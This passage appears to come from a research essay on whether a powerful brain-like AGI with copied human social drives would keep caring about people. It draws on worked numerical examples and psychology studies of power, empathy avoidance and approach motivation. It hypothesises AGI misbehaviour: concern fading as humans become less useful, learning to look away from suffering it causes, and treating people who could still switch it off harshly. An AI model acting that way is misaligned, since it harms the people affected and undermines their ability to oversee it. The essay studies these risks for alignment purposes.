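A worked example shows how much depends on the AGI's goals. A manager has to put a worker in one of two posts. Going by the worker's file, the manager would choose the right post 60% of the time. An hour's conversation would raise that to 80%, a gain in accuracy of 0.2, and would cost the manager 2 points of time and trouble. Suppose that the manager's bonus depends on how well the worker does, so that the right choice is worth 50 points to the manager. The conversation is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, and the manager has it. Without the bonus it is worth nothing, and the manager goes by the file. In general, a purely self-interested agent attends when

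gain in accuracy × own stake > cost of attending.

According to the argument from lost need, the less an agent has at stake in its dealings with others, the less it gains by paying attention to them. If it has nothing at stake, it gains nothing by paying attention, so any effort this takes is enough to make it stop.

Now suppose that the right post is worth 100 points to the worker, and that the manager gives some weight to that. A weight of 0.2 would mean that the manager counts a point for the worker as a fifth of a point. The rule becomes

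gain in accuracy × (own stake + weight × the other's stake) > cost of attending.

| Manager | Own stake | Weight on the worker's 100 points | Value of the conversation | Has it, at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns a bonus, no concern | 50 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| No bonus, no concern | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No bonus, some concern | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | Yes |
| No bonus, slight concern | 0 | 0.02 | 0.4 | No |

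Without the bonus, the manager talks to the worker whenever the weight is above 0.1. For an AGI, the figures would probably be more favourable to talking. Greater capability should make each conversation take less effort, leaving aside what else the AGI could do with its attention. If a conversation took away 0.02 points instead of 2, even the manager in the last row would have it. Greater control over people's lives also gives them a larger stake in the AGI's decisions. Power then strengthens the case for attending to them, provided that the weight stays above zero. The gain in accuracy might shrink, because a very capable agent would often guess right without attending, but then the inattention would do little harm.

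The same sum shows why an agent's attention to someone is a poor guide to how much it cares about them. An agent that gives the worker's losses a weight of 0.02 counts a loss of 100 points to the worker as a loss of 2. It would talk to the worker if talking took little effort, understand what the worker stood to lose, and still take the post away to gain 3 points. A powerful AGI with a tiny amount of concern for people may therefore study them carefully and still treat them badly when it wants something they have.

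The example also assumes that the weight is fixed. If the weight shrinks as the other person becomes less useful or less dangerous, the argument from lost need applies again and is stronger, because the AGI would lose its concern for the person as well as its selfish reason to attend to them.

### Whether concern itself follows usefulness

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides and their colleagues have a theory of this weight, which they call a welfare trade-off ratio. It is the rate at which one person will give up their own welfare for another's. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 towards a friend would give up any amount under $50 so that the friend could get $100. Researchers estimate the ratio by offering people a series of such choices and seeing where they switch from favoring the other person to favoring themselves.

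On this theory, the mind keeps a separate ratio for each person and raises it for kin, for valuable partners and for people able to do harm, since slighting someone strong is risky. Anger is a kind of bargaining, in which the angry person threatens to do harm or withdraw benefits until the other person gives their interests more weight. The threat works better for people who can do more harm or withdraw more benefits. In 2009 Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides reported that physically stronger men did get angry more easily, felt entitled to better treatment and had won more of their conflicts.

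If that were all there was to human concern, copying it into an AGI would be a serious mistake. At first, humans would be valuable partners because they supplied the AGI's electricity, and they would have some ability to harm it because they could cut the electricity off. Both their value and their ability to do harm would fall as the AGI became more capable. A faithful copy of the human mechanism, working as it does in people, would lower humans' ratio accordingly.

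But in this theory, people have one ratio for when the other person can see what they do and respond, and another, called intrinsic, for when the other person will never find out. Strength should matter mostly to the first, since nobody can retaliate for a slight they don't know about. The theory then predicts that a powerful AGI would lose the part of its good conduct that depends on what people can do in return, but could keep the intrinsic part. We can learn little from the anger study about how large the intrinsic part is, because the study measured what strong men expect and how their fights turn out, not how much anyone cares about the weak when nobody is watching.

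Byrnes's proposal doesn't settle the matter either. Sympathy Reward weakens when the other person seems unimportant. If people seem important because of what they can do for the agent or to it, its sympathy will weaken as it depends on them less, which is the same danger that lost need creates. A designer could try to use a different cue, but learning could still cause trouble. A young AGI might grow fond of its makers because they provided most of what it found rewarding. Byrnes's rule is that a desire lasts only while it matches a real pattern in the rewards, so any fondness based on what the makers provided would fade after the AGI began to provide those things for itself.

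### People with no power at all

A direct way to test whether concern for a person depends on their strength is to take that strength away in stages and see how others treat them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the recipient accepts or refuses. If the recipient refuses, neither gets anything, so the proposer has a selfish reason to make a decent offer. *Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf et al., 2008) varied the recipient's power in this game.

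As the balance of power shifted towards the proposers, they offered less, as a theory based on bargaining strength predicts. But when the recipients had no power at all, the offers went up again. Handgraaf and colleagues traced the rise to a change in how proposers saw the situation. Proposers felt a social responsibility towards recipients who were completely powerless. The recipients, however, expected more power to bring them more money, and they particularly disliked having none, even though having none got them better offers than having a little.

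Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt had found something similar when they asked people how strongly they felt they should share fairly. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, people playing a dictator game, in which the other player has no say, felt this more strongly than people playing an ultimatum game. The paper also cites work by Brañas-Garza and colleagues that attributes giving in dictator games to the giver's sense of involvement and responsibility.

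This is good evidence against the idea that human concern rises and falls with the other person's strength. It also suggests that people treat each other worst when one side is weak but still an opponent. That weakens the hope that an AGI would be kind to helpless humans, because it would probably not go from weak to all-powerful in one step. Along the way, humans could still obstruct it a little, and it might see them as weak opponents in a negotiation. Decisions made during that period could be hard to reverse. People who could still threaten to build a rival might never count as powerless.

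The stakes in these games are also small, and the players are strangers of roughly equal standing whose relationship ends with the game. A proposer who feels responsible for a powerless recipient gives up only a little money, once. People might learn this sense of responsibility from their culture, in which case an AGI could know the norm without being motivated to follow it. For that, the drive would have to make following the norm rewarding.

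Parents of infants are a harder case for the bargaining theory because they give up far more than a few dollars, and for years. They attend to a newborn more closely than to almost any adult because it is helpless, getting up several times a night to find out what it wants. Welfare trade-off theory can accommodate this, since kinship raises the ratio regardless of usefulness. Adoptive parents show that this care doesn't depend on detecting shared genes. The brain seems to respond to cues such as a baby's face, its crying and long hours of caring for it, and those cues work even on people who know the child isn't biologically theirs.

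Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, based a proposal on this idea in August 2025. He told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. In the terms of the worked example, a mother gives her baby's welfare a large weight that doesn't depend on her own stake.

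It is less clear whom an AGI with such a concern would care about. A mother can be devoted to her own children and indifferent to the children across the street. An AGI with a similar instinct might become attached to its developers, to whichever people it met during training or to other AGIs. Parental care also has limits. Families in many societies have abandoned newborns during famines, when feeding one child meant starving another. An AGI with plentiful resources would face that choice less often, so this limit may matter less for it.

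### Farmed animals and microbes

Infants are human and soon become adults. How people treat creatures that will always be far less capable than they are is a more worrying precedent. In an exchange with Byrnes, one forum participant argued that human kindness shrinks as the other creature becomes less like us. People feel a lot for other humans, less for apes, and less again for the mammals they farm by the billion, and even exceptionally good people feel almost nothing for microbes. If our social instincts make us kind to others in proportion to how similar they are to us, then copying those instincts into an AGI would make it kind mainly to other AGIs.

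Byrnes guesses that the brainstem runs crude checks on sensory input, and that these checks switch on the social instincts. He doesn't think the instincts depend on similarity, since dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He thinks people like elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move. The best-studied check, for faces, seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. Programmers could choose which checks an AGI has. Byrnes says that, with an ordinary image classifier, it would be straightforward to make an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

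The animal cases support him against the theory that concern follows usefulness. Hens are far more useful than most pet cats, yet people lavish attention on the cats. A farmer needs the hens' eggs but not their goodwill, and so can ignore how they feel as long as they keep laying. Apart from any gap in power, people have a good reason to be indifferent to microbes, which almost certainly feel nothing. An AGI would not have that reason to be indifferent to humans, because humans have feelings.

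Pigs are a difficult case for Byrnes's answer. They have faces, and most people believe that they feel pain, but billions of people eat them. Byrnes has remarked that human social instincts sometimes shape how a person relates to an animal and sometimes play no part. His example of the second was factory farming. One likely reason is that most people who eat pork rarely see a live pig, so a check that responds to faces is rarely triggered.

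An AGI that no longer needed to deal with individuals could stop feeling concern for them in the same way, even if its drives were well chosen. It might manage people through statistics, so that nothing triggered its concern for any of them. A designer could guard against this by making the concern respond to the thought of people as well as the sight of them, as Sympathy Reward does in Byrnes's account, and by giving the AGI a lasting desire to find out how they are. But a concern that is easier to trigger might also extend to microbes or teddy bears. Byrnes considers that just as serious a problem, since the AGI might then sacrifice people's interests to theirs.

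Byrnes also worries that adult social emotions may develop only through many live conversations with real people, which would be slow and expensive to provide. Developers in a hurry could be tempted to train the AGI mostly among copies of itself. He thinks no one can predict whether an AGI that acquired its social instincts this way would treat humans as members of its group, as outsiders or as things to which those instincts don't apply.

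## Limited attention and the avoidance of costly sympathy

In the worked example, the manager loses 2 points by spending an hour in conversation. That figure combines the value of whatever else the manager could have done with the hour, which economists call its opportunity cost, with the unpleasantness of the conversation. A manager might skip a talk with a worker because a budget is due at noon, or because the worker's wife has just died and the talk would be painful. Thinking faster would help with the budget, but it is much less clear that it would help with the painful conversation.

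### Too many people to know

A manager who gives each of 8 staff an hour a week spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on this. With 80 staff, the same habit would take 80 hours, so the manager starts thinking about "the night shift" or "the new graduates" and applies one impression to everyone in the group. This is the attentional overload in Fiske's theory, and it would happen even if the manager's bonus depended on all 80 workers. A call-centre worker with 100 callers a day has the same problem, so it doesn't require power either.

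The direct evidence for overload is weaker than the evidence for dependence. *Power Can Increase Stereotyping* compared managers and subordinates in the hotel industry as they judged whether someone suited a job. The subordinates paid more attention to details about the individual and to social information in general. Overload could explain this difference, but so could the managers' lack of dependence, and the managers probably also differed from the subordinates in age and experience.

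Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether overload makes powerful people less attentive to subordinates. Extra duties distracted Overbeck and Park's powerful volunteers from the people under them, but memorising digits had little effect. The University of Connecticut's overview *Power and Cognition* describes a theory by Ana Guinote and colleagues that would explain this. It holds that people attend to whatever bears on their current goal, so a boss deciding whom to trust with an important task studies the staff closely. A cleaner test of overload would vary the number of subordinates and keep everything else the same. Bendahan and colleagues varied the number of followers in their money game, but they measured what the leaders took rather than how closely they attended to their followers.

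### An attention budget for an AGI

An AGI could have far more attention available than any human manager. If 1,000 copies ran at 100 times human speed without sleeping, they would do 100,000 subjective years of thinking each calendar year. Giving one subjective minute a year to each of 8 billion people would take about 15,200 of those years.

| Attention per person per year | Subjective years needed | Share of the supply | Copies needed |
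|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15,200 | 15% | About 150 |
| 6.6 minutes | 100,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 152,000 | 152% | About 1,520 |
| 1 hour | 913,000 | 913% | About 9,100 |

Even this system couldn't spend ten minutes a year on everyone, and ten minutes is little time to get to know somebody. But its owners, or the AGI itself, could add copies. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that brain-like AGI would need far less computing power than most people imagine. If that is right, 9,100 copies might not be very expensive. Greater capability could greatly raise the limit on attention, though it would not remove it.

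Some kinds of attention would remain scarce. The table applies better to reading someone's records than to talking with them, because people can't speak 100 times faster. A copy that gave one person its undivided attention for a calendar minute would use up 100 subjective minutes, and the 1,000 copies could give each human only about four seconds of this attention a year. To do better, each copy would have to hold many conversations at once, thinking about each one only when it was time to reply.

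The other difficulty is that a more capable agent gives up more by spending time on people. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour has as many hours in the day as a law student, but gives up more by spending one of them chatting. The AGI could spend its 15,200 years designing computer chips instead. If its other goals were limited, it would eventually run out of better uses for its time, and people would get some of what was left. If it always wanted more chips, it might never have any spare time, however many copies it ran. Overload therefore depends on the AGI's goals as well as its hardware, and adding copies addresses only the hardware.

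### Why more attention need not bring more concern

An AGI with enough computing power to attend to everyone would know people better, but the extra computing power wouldn't change how much weight it gave to their welfare. Similarly, a tax office that hired enough inspectors to read every return by hand would know much more about the taxpayers but would still try to collect the same amount from them.

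Byrnes's *Social drives 1* lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to a suffering person.

- The person never comes to mind.
- The person comes to mind, but not as a person, for example because attention rests on a deformity and not on the face.
- The person seems to be an enemy, in which case the suffering starts to feel good.
- The person seems unimportant, which weakens sympathy without switching it off.
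- The person seems to be doing well when they aren't.

Spare capacity makes the first failure easier to avoid, and it should help with the last, since closer study corrects mistakes. It does nothing about the other three. For example, an AGI could spend an hour on each person and still regard them all as complicated machines.

If 1,000 copies of an AGI divided 8 billion people among themselves, each copy would have 8 million. The copy that decided whether to flood a valley might never have read about the people living there, in which case it would rely on a summary from the copies that had. A summary of 8 million lives has to group people into categories, as overloaded managers do. Copies that could share memories perfectly would avoid this problem, but sharing memories also takes attention.

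### How sympathy can teach an agent to look away

Attending to someone's suffering can also be unpleasant, and in Byrnes's account the unpleasantness comes from sympathy itself. The displeasure that gives people a reason to relieve a friend's suffering also gives them a reason to stop Sympathy Reward from firing, through any of the five failures above. The simplest way is to look away and think about something else. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer deserves it, doesn't really feel it, or will be fine.

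To see how this could arise in a brain-like AGI, imagine one that runs a city's housing and has a copied Sympathy Reward.

1. The AGI opens a file and learns that a family it evicted now sleeps in a car. It registers them as people, and the reward function sends a negative reward.
2. The learning algorithm lowers the value of whatever led up to that moment, including opening the file.
3. Several thoughts now compete. One is a plan to find the family a flat. Another is to close the file. A third is that families like this one usually have relatives to stay with.
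4. The thought that ends the displeasure brings relief, so the learning algorithm raises its value.
5. The same thought comes more readily with the next file. Eventually the AGI may not open such files at all.

The AGI could become callous without deciding to. Byrnes writes that even humans constantly make a subconscious "decision" to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that it depends substantially on which feels better.

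Closing the file may not bring relief. Byrnes points out that a person who sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes does not feel safe, because the brain's reward circuits respond to the belief that the spider is nearby. Sympathy works the same way and can hurt from a distance. The AGI would have to stop thinking about the family or think about them differently.

A very capable AGI would probably find it hard to forget what it knows about people. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gave the example of a cyber-security expert whose skills allow them to see that someone is about to be hurt. Losing the skills would spare the expert the sympathetic pain, but the skills also pay for a nice house, so the brain keeps them. An AGI that ran a city would likewise need accurate knowledge of its residents for many purposes. Changing how the AGI saw the residents would then be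 a better way to avoid sympathetic pain than erasing its knowledge of them. This could produce an AGI that understood people extremely well but no longer saw them as people who mattered.

The AGI's moral circle, the set of beings it cares about, would then be wrong. In principle, the pressure could also widen the circle, since an agent could enjoy more happiness by seeing feelings in cheerful objects, but Byrnes struggles to think of people who do this. He does think that anxiety can draw people's attention to possible suffering, as when someone can't shake the worry that insects are in pain. Still, the ordinary pull of pleasure and displeasure seems mostly to shrink the circle. The circle can also change for social reasons. Byrnes describes people who see bees as automatons until their friends start caring about bees, and others who change in the opposite direction.

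A programmer who copied Sympathy Reward would therefore probably copy the temptation to look away too. The temptation comes from combining an unpleasant signal with a learner that can steer its own thoughts, as any capable AGI must, so the programmer couldn't simply leave it out like a separate drive such as spite. Removing the displeasure would remove the temptation, but also much of the reason to help.

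Byrnes is more puzzled by why people sometimes keep paying attention to suffering than by why they look away. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, that anxiety forces their attention back to the sufferer, and that love and an innate interest in other people also play a part. An AGI with Sympathy Reward but none of these would be tempted to look away and would lack what can stop humans from doing so.

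### What power adds

Everybody is tempted to look away from suffering, so power would corrupt an AGI this way only if it strengthened the temptation. Power plausibly does this by giving an agent control over what it sees. A king can have beggars cleared from his route, while a shopkeeper has to walk past them. Powerful people also tend to be responsible for more suffering, and those who suffer are less able to make them look at it.

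But power also makes it easier to help. The AGI in the example can end its displeasure either by housing the family or by ceasing to care about them, and it will tend to learn whichever is easier. It may have thousands of flats to offer, where a poor neighbour may have none. If greater capability reduced the difficulty of helping faster than the difficulty of making excuses, a powerful AGI would be less tempted than a weak one to stop caring.

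This reassuring argument works best for suffering that the AGI did not cause, such as disease. When its own plans cause the suffering, helping means giving up part of those plans, and greater capability may not make that sacrifice any smaller. If a power station on the family's land is worth 1,000 points to the AGI, it gives up 1,000 points by leaving them there, however clever it is. It would give up almost nothing by telling itself a comfortable story about the family instead, and a very capable AGI might be good at inventing one. The danger is therefore greatest where the AGI's other goals conflict with people's interests.

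### Whether people avoid sympathy

Psychologists have tested part of Byrnes's claim by giving people a chance to avoid sharing someone's feelings. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In one version, both decks led to photographs of child refugees. Volunteers were told to feel what the child felt and write a sentence about it if they chose one deck, or to stay detached and write down the child's age and gender if they chose the other. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, volunteers tended to choose the detached deck, even though nobody asked them for money or help.

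The volunteers rated empathy as more effortful and more unpleasant, and thought they were worse at it. People no longer avoided empathy when the researchers made them feel more effective at it. Empathy seemed burdensome even when the emotions were positive, which Byrnes's account doesn't predict, since sharing a friend's joy should be pleasant. Some of the burden is apparently just mental work, which a more capable AGI might find easy.

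Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, found that people's choice to empathize also depends on the alternative, which in this study was describing the people pictured. Their 296 volunteers chose to share feelings 34% of the time for pictures of one person and 53% of the time for pictures of a group. On a five-point scale, they rated sharing feelings as 0.82 points more effortful than describing when the picture showed one person, but only 0.16 points more when it showed a group, mainly because groups were also harder to describe. The group pictures also showed a wider range of emotions, which could explain some of the result. Still, it fits the idea that people compare the effort of empathy with the effort of whatever else they could be doing.

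Two smaller studies with the same kind of task cast doubt on the idea that people avoid empathy because it feels effortful. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, people who found empathy more effortful were no less likely to choose it. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy volunteers rated empathy as clearly more effortful than detachment, but their ratings had almost no relation to their choices (a correlation of −0.09). Samples this small can easily miss a moderate relationship.

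In the closest test of Byrnes's claim, *The Emotional Cost of Humanity* (Cameron, Harris and Payne, 2016) found that people were especially likely to deny mental states to stigmatised people, such as drug addicts, if they wanted to avoid emotional exhaustion. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* reports that this effect went away when the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding. So how people expect sympathy to feel can affect whether they see someone as having a mind, as Byrnes's account requires. This doesn't show that power increases the effect. In two studies for a doctoral thesis, Johnson (2023) found that social power did not affect what people said about how human various social groups were. However, that measure detects only dehumanisation that people will admit to, and people who have learned to avoid attending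 to others' feelings may not know they do it.

People also sometimes work hard to spare others pain. Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, offered 50 volunteers a choice between six painful electric shocks and a smaller number in return for squeezing a handgrip hard. The shocks were for the volunteer in half the trials and for a stranger in the other half. The volunteers worked about as hard for the stranger as for themselves, although in earlier studies people had worked less hard to win money for others than for themselves. The stranger was a confederate who never received a shock, but the main pattern remained after excluding the six volunteers who suspected something.

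The results may differ from those of the card task because each trial in this experiment reminded the volunteer of the stranger's pain, and the volunteer could reduce it with a squeeze. In the card task, people could easily avoid the refugee's feelings and could do nothing to help. Together, the experiments suggest that sympathy leads to help when help is possible and the suffering is hard to ignore. A powerful AGI could usually help, but it might also find suffering very easy to ignore.

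### Powerful people listening to distress

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied how people who feel powerful respond face to face to someone else's suffering. They put 118 students into same-sex pairs of strangers. Each student described something from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain, while their partner listened and could ask questions. Nearly a third of the stories were about death or serious illness. The students had already completed a questionnaire about their power in relationships, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want".

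Listeners with a low sense of power felt more distress and compassion the more distressed the speaker was, but in listeners with a high sense of power, neither feeling rose with the speaker's distress. Independent raters judged the stories told to the high-power listeners to be somewhat more intense, so milder stories don't explain the difference.

The powerful listeners seemed to notice the speaker's distress about as well as the less powerful listeners did, though neither group was very accurate. The correlation between the powerful listeners' ratings of the distress and the speaker's own ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the less powerful.

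The researchers also recorded respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the way the heart speeds up and slows down with breathing. It reflects the calming influence of the vagus nerve and tends to increase when people regulate their emotions. It rose in powerful listeners as the speaker became more distressed, but not in less powerful ones. This may mean that the powerful listeners were damping down sympathy as it began, as Byrnes's account would predict, since indifferent listeners would have had no emotion to calm. Van Kleef and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, and heart rhythms can change for many reasons.

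The researchers prefer a motivational explanation. Powerful listeners were less interested in befriending the speaker, and after adjusting for that, the researchers no longer found a relationship between the speaker's distress and the less powerful listeners' feelings. But the students answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so those who had felt little compassion might have lost interest in the friendship as a result. If the researchers are right, the study supports lack of dependence as much as avoidance, because people with plenty of friends have less need of another.

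A more basic weakness is that the study didn't assign power to participants, so confidence and secure friendships may explain both why some people feel powerful and why they stay calm when strangers cry. The listeners also had no control over the person they listened to. The results are consistent with power weakening sympathy, but they can't show that it does.

### Surgeons and distant officials

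Most experienced surgeons evidently still care whether their patients recover, which is hard to explain on the avoidance account. Surgeons have great power over their patients and spend their careers close to injury and fear. If repeated sympathy simply taught people that sufferers don't count, experienced surgeons should have stopped caring.

This may be partly because surgeons dull the feeling only when it would get in the way. During an operation the patient is unconscious and mostly covered by drapes, and the surgeon concentrates on an organ, but afterwards the surgeon talks to the patient again. Attending to the organ and not the person is one of Byrnes's five failures, but here it helps the patient. Surgeons can also usually do something about the suffering, and the card experiments suggest that people avoid empathy less when they feel effective. The avoidance account predicts that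 surgeons would be more tempted to keep away from patients they can't help, perhaps by making shorter visits to someone with an inoperable tumour. Evidence that they visit such patients just as long and as willingly would count against the account.

Surgeons show that an agent can feel less sympathy at a given moment without giving people's welfare less weight. But other things may help sustain their concern, including pride in their work, colleagues who notice carelessness, and courts. An AGI might have none of these unless its makers supplied them.

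An official who cuts a disability benefit from an office 200 miles away sees no suffering, so there is little displeasure to avoid. The official can be indifferent without having learned to look away, because the claimants never come to mind as people. Byrnes thinks that reading about a distant earthquake affects us weakly for a similar reason, since the news is several steps removed from the sights and sounds that trigger sympathy most directly. But distance doesn't always prevent sympathy. The volunteers with the handgrip never met the stranger either, though they knew the stranger's name and had felt the same kind of shock themselves.

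The official's response to a chance to learn more would help distinguish indifference from avoidance. An official who is merely uninformed should be willing to read a claimant's letter, would learn from it, and might change the policy afterwards. One who is avoiding sympathy will find reasons not to read the letter, or will read it looking for signs that the writer is exaggerating, so more information might only give that official more practice at making excuses.

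An AGI might have enough capacity to imagine each person's life as vividly as if it had met them, or it could work from statistics. If one person in ten were suffering badly, imagining everyone's life for a minute a year would mean about 1,500 subjective years of sympathy with sufferers each year. Divided among 1,000 copies, that would take up about a year and a half of every hundred subjective years each copy lived. Running faster wouldn't make that time less unpleasant. Working from statistics would be more comfortable, so an AGI that learns to avoid displeasure would tend to drift towards it. If the copies shared what they learned, an excuse for avoiding sympathy that worked for one could soon become a habit in all of them.

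## Approach motivation and the pleasure of having power

Looking away changes what an agent thinks about, but power might also change how the agent weighs the things it does think about, making gains more attractive and risks less worrying. Psychologists have mostly explained the effects of power this way since 2003. A separate idea is that people enjoy having power over others. Either could make a powerful person behave badly without making them worse at understanding people, but only parts of each would carry over to a brain-like AGI.

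### One system for wanting and another for worrying

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, built their theory on the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's distinction between two brain systems. The approach system makes an animal notice good things, such as food or a mate, and go after them. The inhibition system works as an alarm that interrupts whatever the animal is doing, makes it watchful and feels unpleasant.

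Powerful people have more rewards and more freedom than others, so Keltner and colleagues expected power to activate the approach system. People with little power face more threats and punishment and have to fit in with other people's wishes, which should activate the inhibition system.

| | Prediction for more power | Prediction for less power |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | More good feelings | More bad feelings |
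| Attention | Rewards | Threats and punishment |
| Thinking about people | Quick and automatic | Slow and deliberate |
| Behaviour | Uninhibited | Inhibited |
| Use of people | Others are means to one's own ends | Oneself is a means to others' ends |

The theory also predicts that powerful people will behave inappropriately more often. The strength of these effects should depend on how secure the person's power is and whether they have to answer to anyone.

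This differs from the loss of attention that Fiske described. A boss may know a junior colleague well and wish her well, but still interrupt her because he has an idea he likes and doesn't worry about how talking over her will look.

### What the studies found

In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants, and found support for it. Power was associated with attention to rewards, automatic thinking, good moods and uninhibited behaviour, and lack of power with the opposites. The associations were larger for approach than for inhibition, so power seems to increase people's interest in opportunities more than it reduces their worry.

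There is far more evidence for this than for an effect of power on empathy, but it doesn't show that power makes people care less about others. Someone can be cheerful, quick and bold and still be kind. Some of the association may also exist because people with these traits are more likely to gain power. According to *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), extraversion is the broad personality trait that contributes most to gaining power, and extraverts are assertive and cheerful to begin with.

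Sabey and colleagues also examined how power leads to bold behaviour. Their mediation analysis traced the effect partly through attention and thinking, but mostly through feelings. This kind of analysis checks whether power predicts feelings, whether feelings predict behaviour, and whether the link between power and behaviour shrinks after adjusting for feelings.

Different causes can produce the same numbers. A manager may speak boldly in a meeting, win the argument and feel good afterwards, in which case the behaviour caused the feeling. Good health might make another manager both cheerful and bold. Assigning power at random doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenter still hasn't assigned the feelings. A better test would be to put some powerful people in a bad mood and see whether they became as cautious as everyone else.

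Whether good moods cause the boldness or only accompany it would matter to a designer. Leaving moods out of an AGI would remove that link between power and behaviour only if they cause the boldness.

In a Chinese meta-analysis of 261 effects, Wei and Jiao (2025) distinguished the power people hold from the power they feel they have. Felt power explained behaviour better. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited, perhaps because real positions come with duties and scrutiny. An AGI might have immense actual power without feeling powerful, and it might have no duties and face no scrutiny, so neither effect transfers easily.

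Guinote reports that people whose power is unstable feel threatened and watch others' emotions more closely, and that teachers and other caregivers who feel powerless punish more. An AGI that inherited the human response to threat might therefore pay close attention to people who could still switch it off, and treat them harshly.

### Whether power only magnifies what is there

In *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey compares power to caffeine: "It enhances or ignites what would normally be there." His review links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He therefore advises companies to carefully select or train the people they give power to.

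Experiments lend this view some support. Galinsky et al. (2003), in *From power to action*, found that people prompted to feel powerful took more action, whether it served their own interests or the public's. Guinote describes work by Serena Chen and colleagues in which power made people who believe in tit for tat more selfish and people who care about others' needs more helpful.

Guinote thinks that power magnifies the pursuit of whatever goals people have, and disputes the idea that it mainly makes them seek pleasure. One piece of evidence comes from monkeys that had similar levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in wanting things and working for them, while they lived alone. After researchers housed them in groups, the dominant monkeys had higher levels, but the subordinates took more cocaine when it was available. Some evidence also suggests that powerful people prefer to wait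 for a larger sum of money rather than take a smaller one at once. If power simply made its holders seek pleasure, the dominant monkeys should have taken more cocaine and the powerful people should have taken the smaller sum.

This would be good in an AGI with good goals, since power would make it pursue them harder. But magnifying an agent's existing motives can still change how it behaves overall. Suppose an agent has a strong wish to be helpful, which already governs most of what it does, and a weak wish to bully people, which it usually holds back. If both wishes doubled in strength, the agent would be about as helpful as before but would bully people more often.

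The magnifier view is also hard to test after the fact, because one can always say that a ruler was cruel all along. But in the money game where leaders decided everyone's payouts, honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power. If power only magnified existing traits, it should have made the honest leaders' honesty more visible.

### Valuing people for their use

The theory's prediction that comes closest to a loss of regard is that powerful people see others as means. Gruenfeld, who helped write the theory, tested this prediction with colleagues in 2008. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they first found that executives had a stronger tendency than business students to see their relationships as instruments for their own success. They then ran five experiments, varying how powerful the volunteers felt and what goals they had. Volunteers who felt powerful preferred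 people who could advance their goals, even if these people weren't very nice.

Fast et al. (2012) conclude that powerful people objectify others, or treat them as tools, only when they have an active goal that this helps them reach. Gruenfeld doesn't think this is always bad, because nobody can build a company or save the world without getting other people to do things. For example, a surgeon who needs an anaesthetist should care more about how competent they are than how likable they are.

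Approach motivation may not be the cause, though. Schaerer and colleagues recruited 900 people from each of two online panels and had them describe a subordinate, an equal or a superior at work. Half then rated statements such as "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her". The other half rated how likely they were to speak first in a meeting or on a call with that person.

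Speaking first followed the pattern that approach theory predicts. In the second panel, which was preregistered, people averaged 5.43 out of 7 with a subordinate, 5.13 with an equal and 4.50 with a superior. Objectification did not follow this pattern. It averaged 4.43 with a subordinate, 3.81 with an equal and 4.55 with a superior, and the first panel gave similar results. If approach motivation caused objectification, people should have objectified superiors the least.

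Schaerer and colleagues suggest that unequal relationships are exchanges that each side enters for what it can get. For example, an employer sees an employee as a source of labour, while the employee sees the employer as a source of income. People may also have chosen friends when asked to describe an equal, which would make equal relationships look warmer than they usually are.

An AGI that got nothing from people would have no exchange with them, so the greater danger is to people who are no longer useful, as it is when an AGI stops needing people. But if one of its goals was for a particular person to do well, no machine could replace that person, just as a cleverer girl could not replace a daughter whose parents want her to be happy.

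### Beliefs about penalties and the weight on them

Approach theory covers two changes that have very different prospects in an AGI. Writing the choice as a sum helps to separate them:

value of an action = *a* × expected reward − *b* × expected penalty.

The expected reward is the size of the reward multiplied by its probability, and the expected penalty is calculated the same way. The weights *a* and *b* set how strongly the agent responds to gains and losses in general. The agent acts if the value is above zero.

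Suppose a governor wants a farmer's field. The field is worth 100 points to the governor, and the chance of getting it is 90%, so the expected reward is 90. A court has a 50% chance of imposing a fine of 400 points, so the expected penalty is 200. With both weights at 1, the value is 90 − 200 = −110, and the governor leaves the field alone.

Now suppose that the governor gains the right to appoint the judges, and the chance of a fine falls to 5%. The expected penalty falls to 20, the value of taking the field is 90 − 20 = 70, and the governor takes it. The governor acts differently because of correctly noticing that the courts are less of a risk, not because of a change in temperament.

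In a different case, the courts stay independent, but power raises the governor's weight on rewards to 1.5 and lowers the weight on penalties to 0.5. The value of taking the field is then 1.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 200 = 35, so the governor takes it, though the risk is still 50%.

These governors don't care about the farmer at all. A governor with some sympathy would also feel distress at ruining him, which we can count as a guaranteed penalty of 100 points.

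| The governor's position | Chance of a fine | Weights on reward and penalty | Value without sympathy | Value with sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaining power | 50% | 1 and 1 | −110 | −210 |
| Appoints the judges | 5% | 1 and 1 | 70 | −30 |
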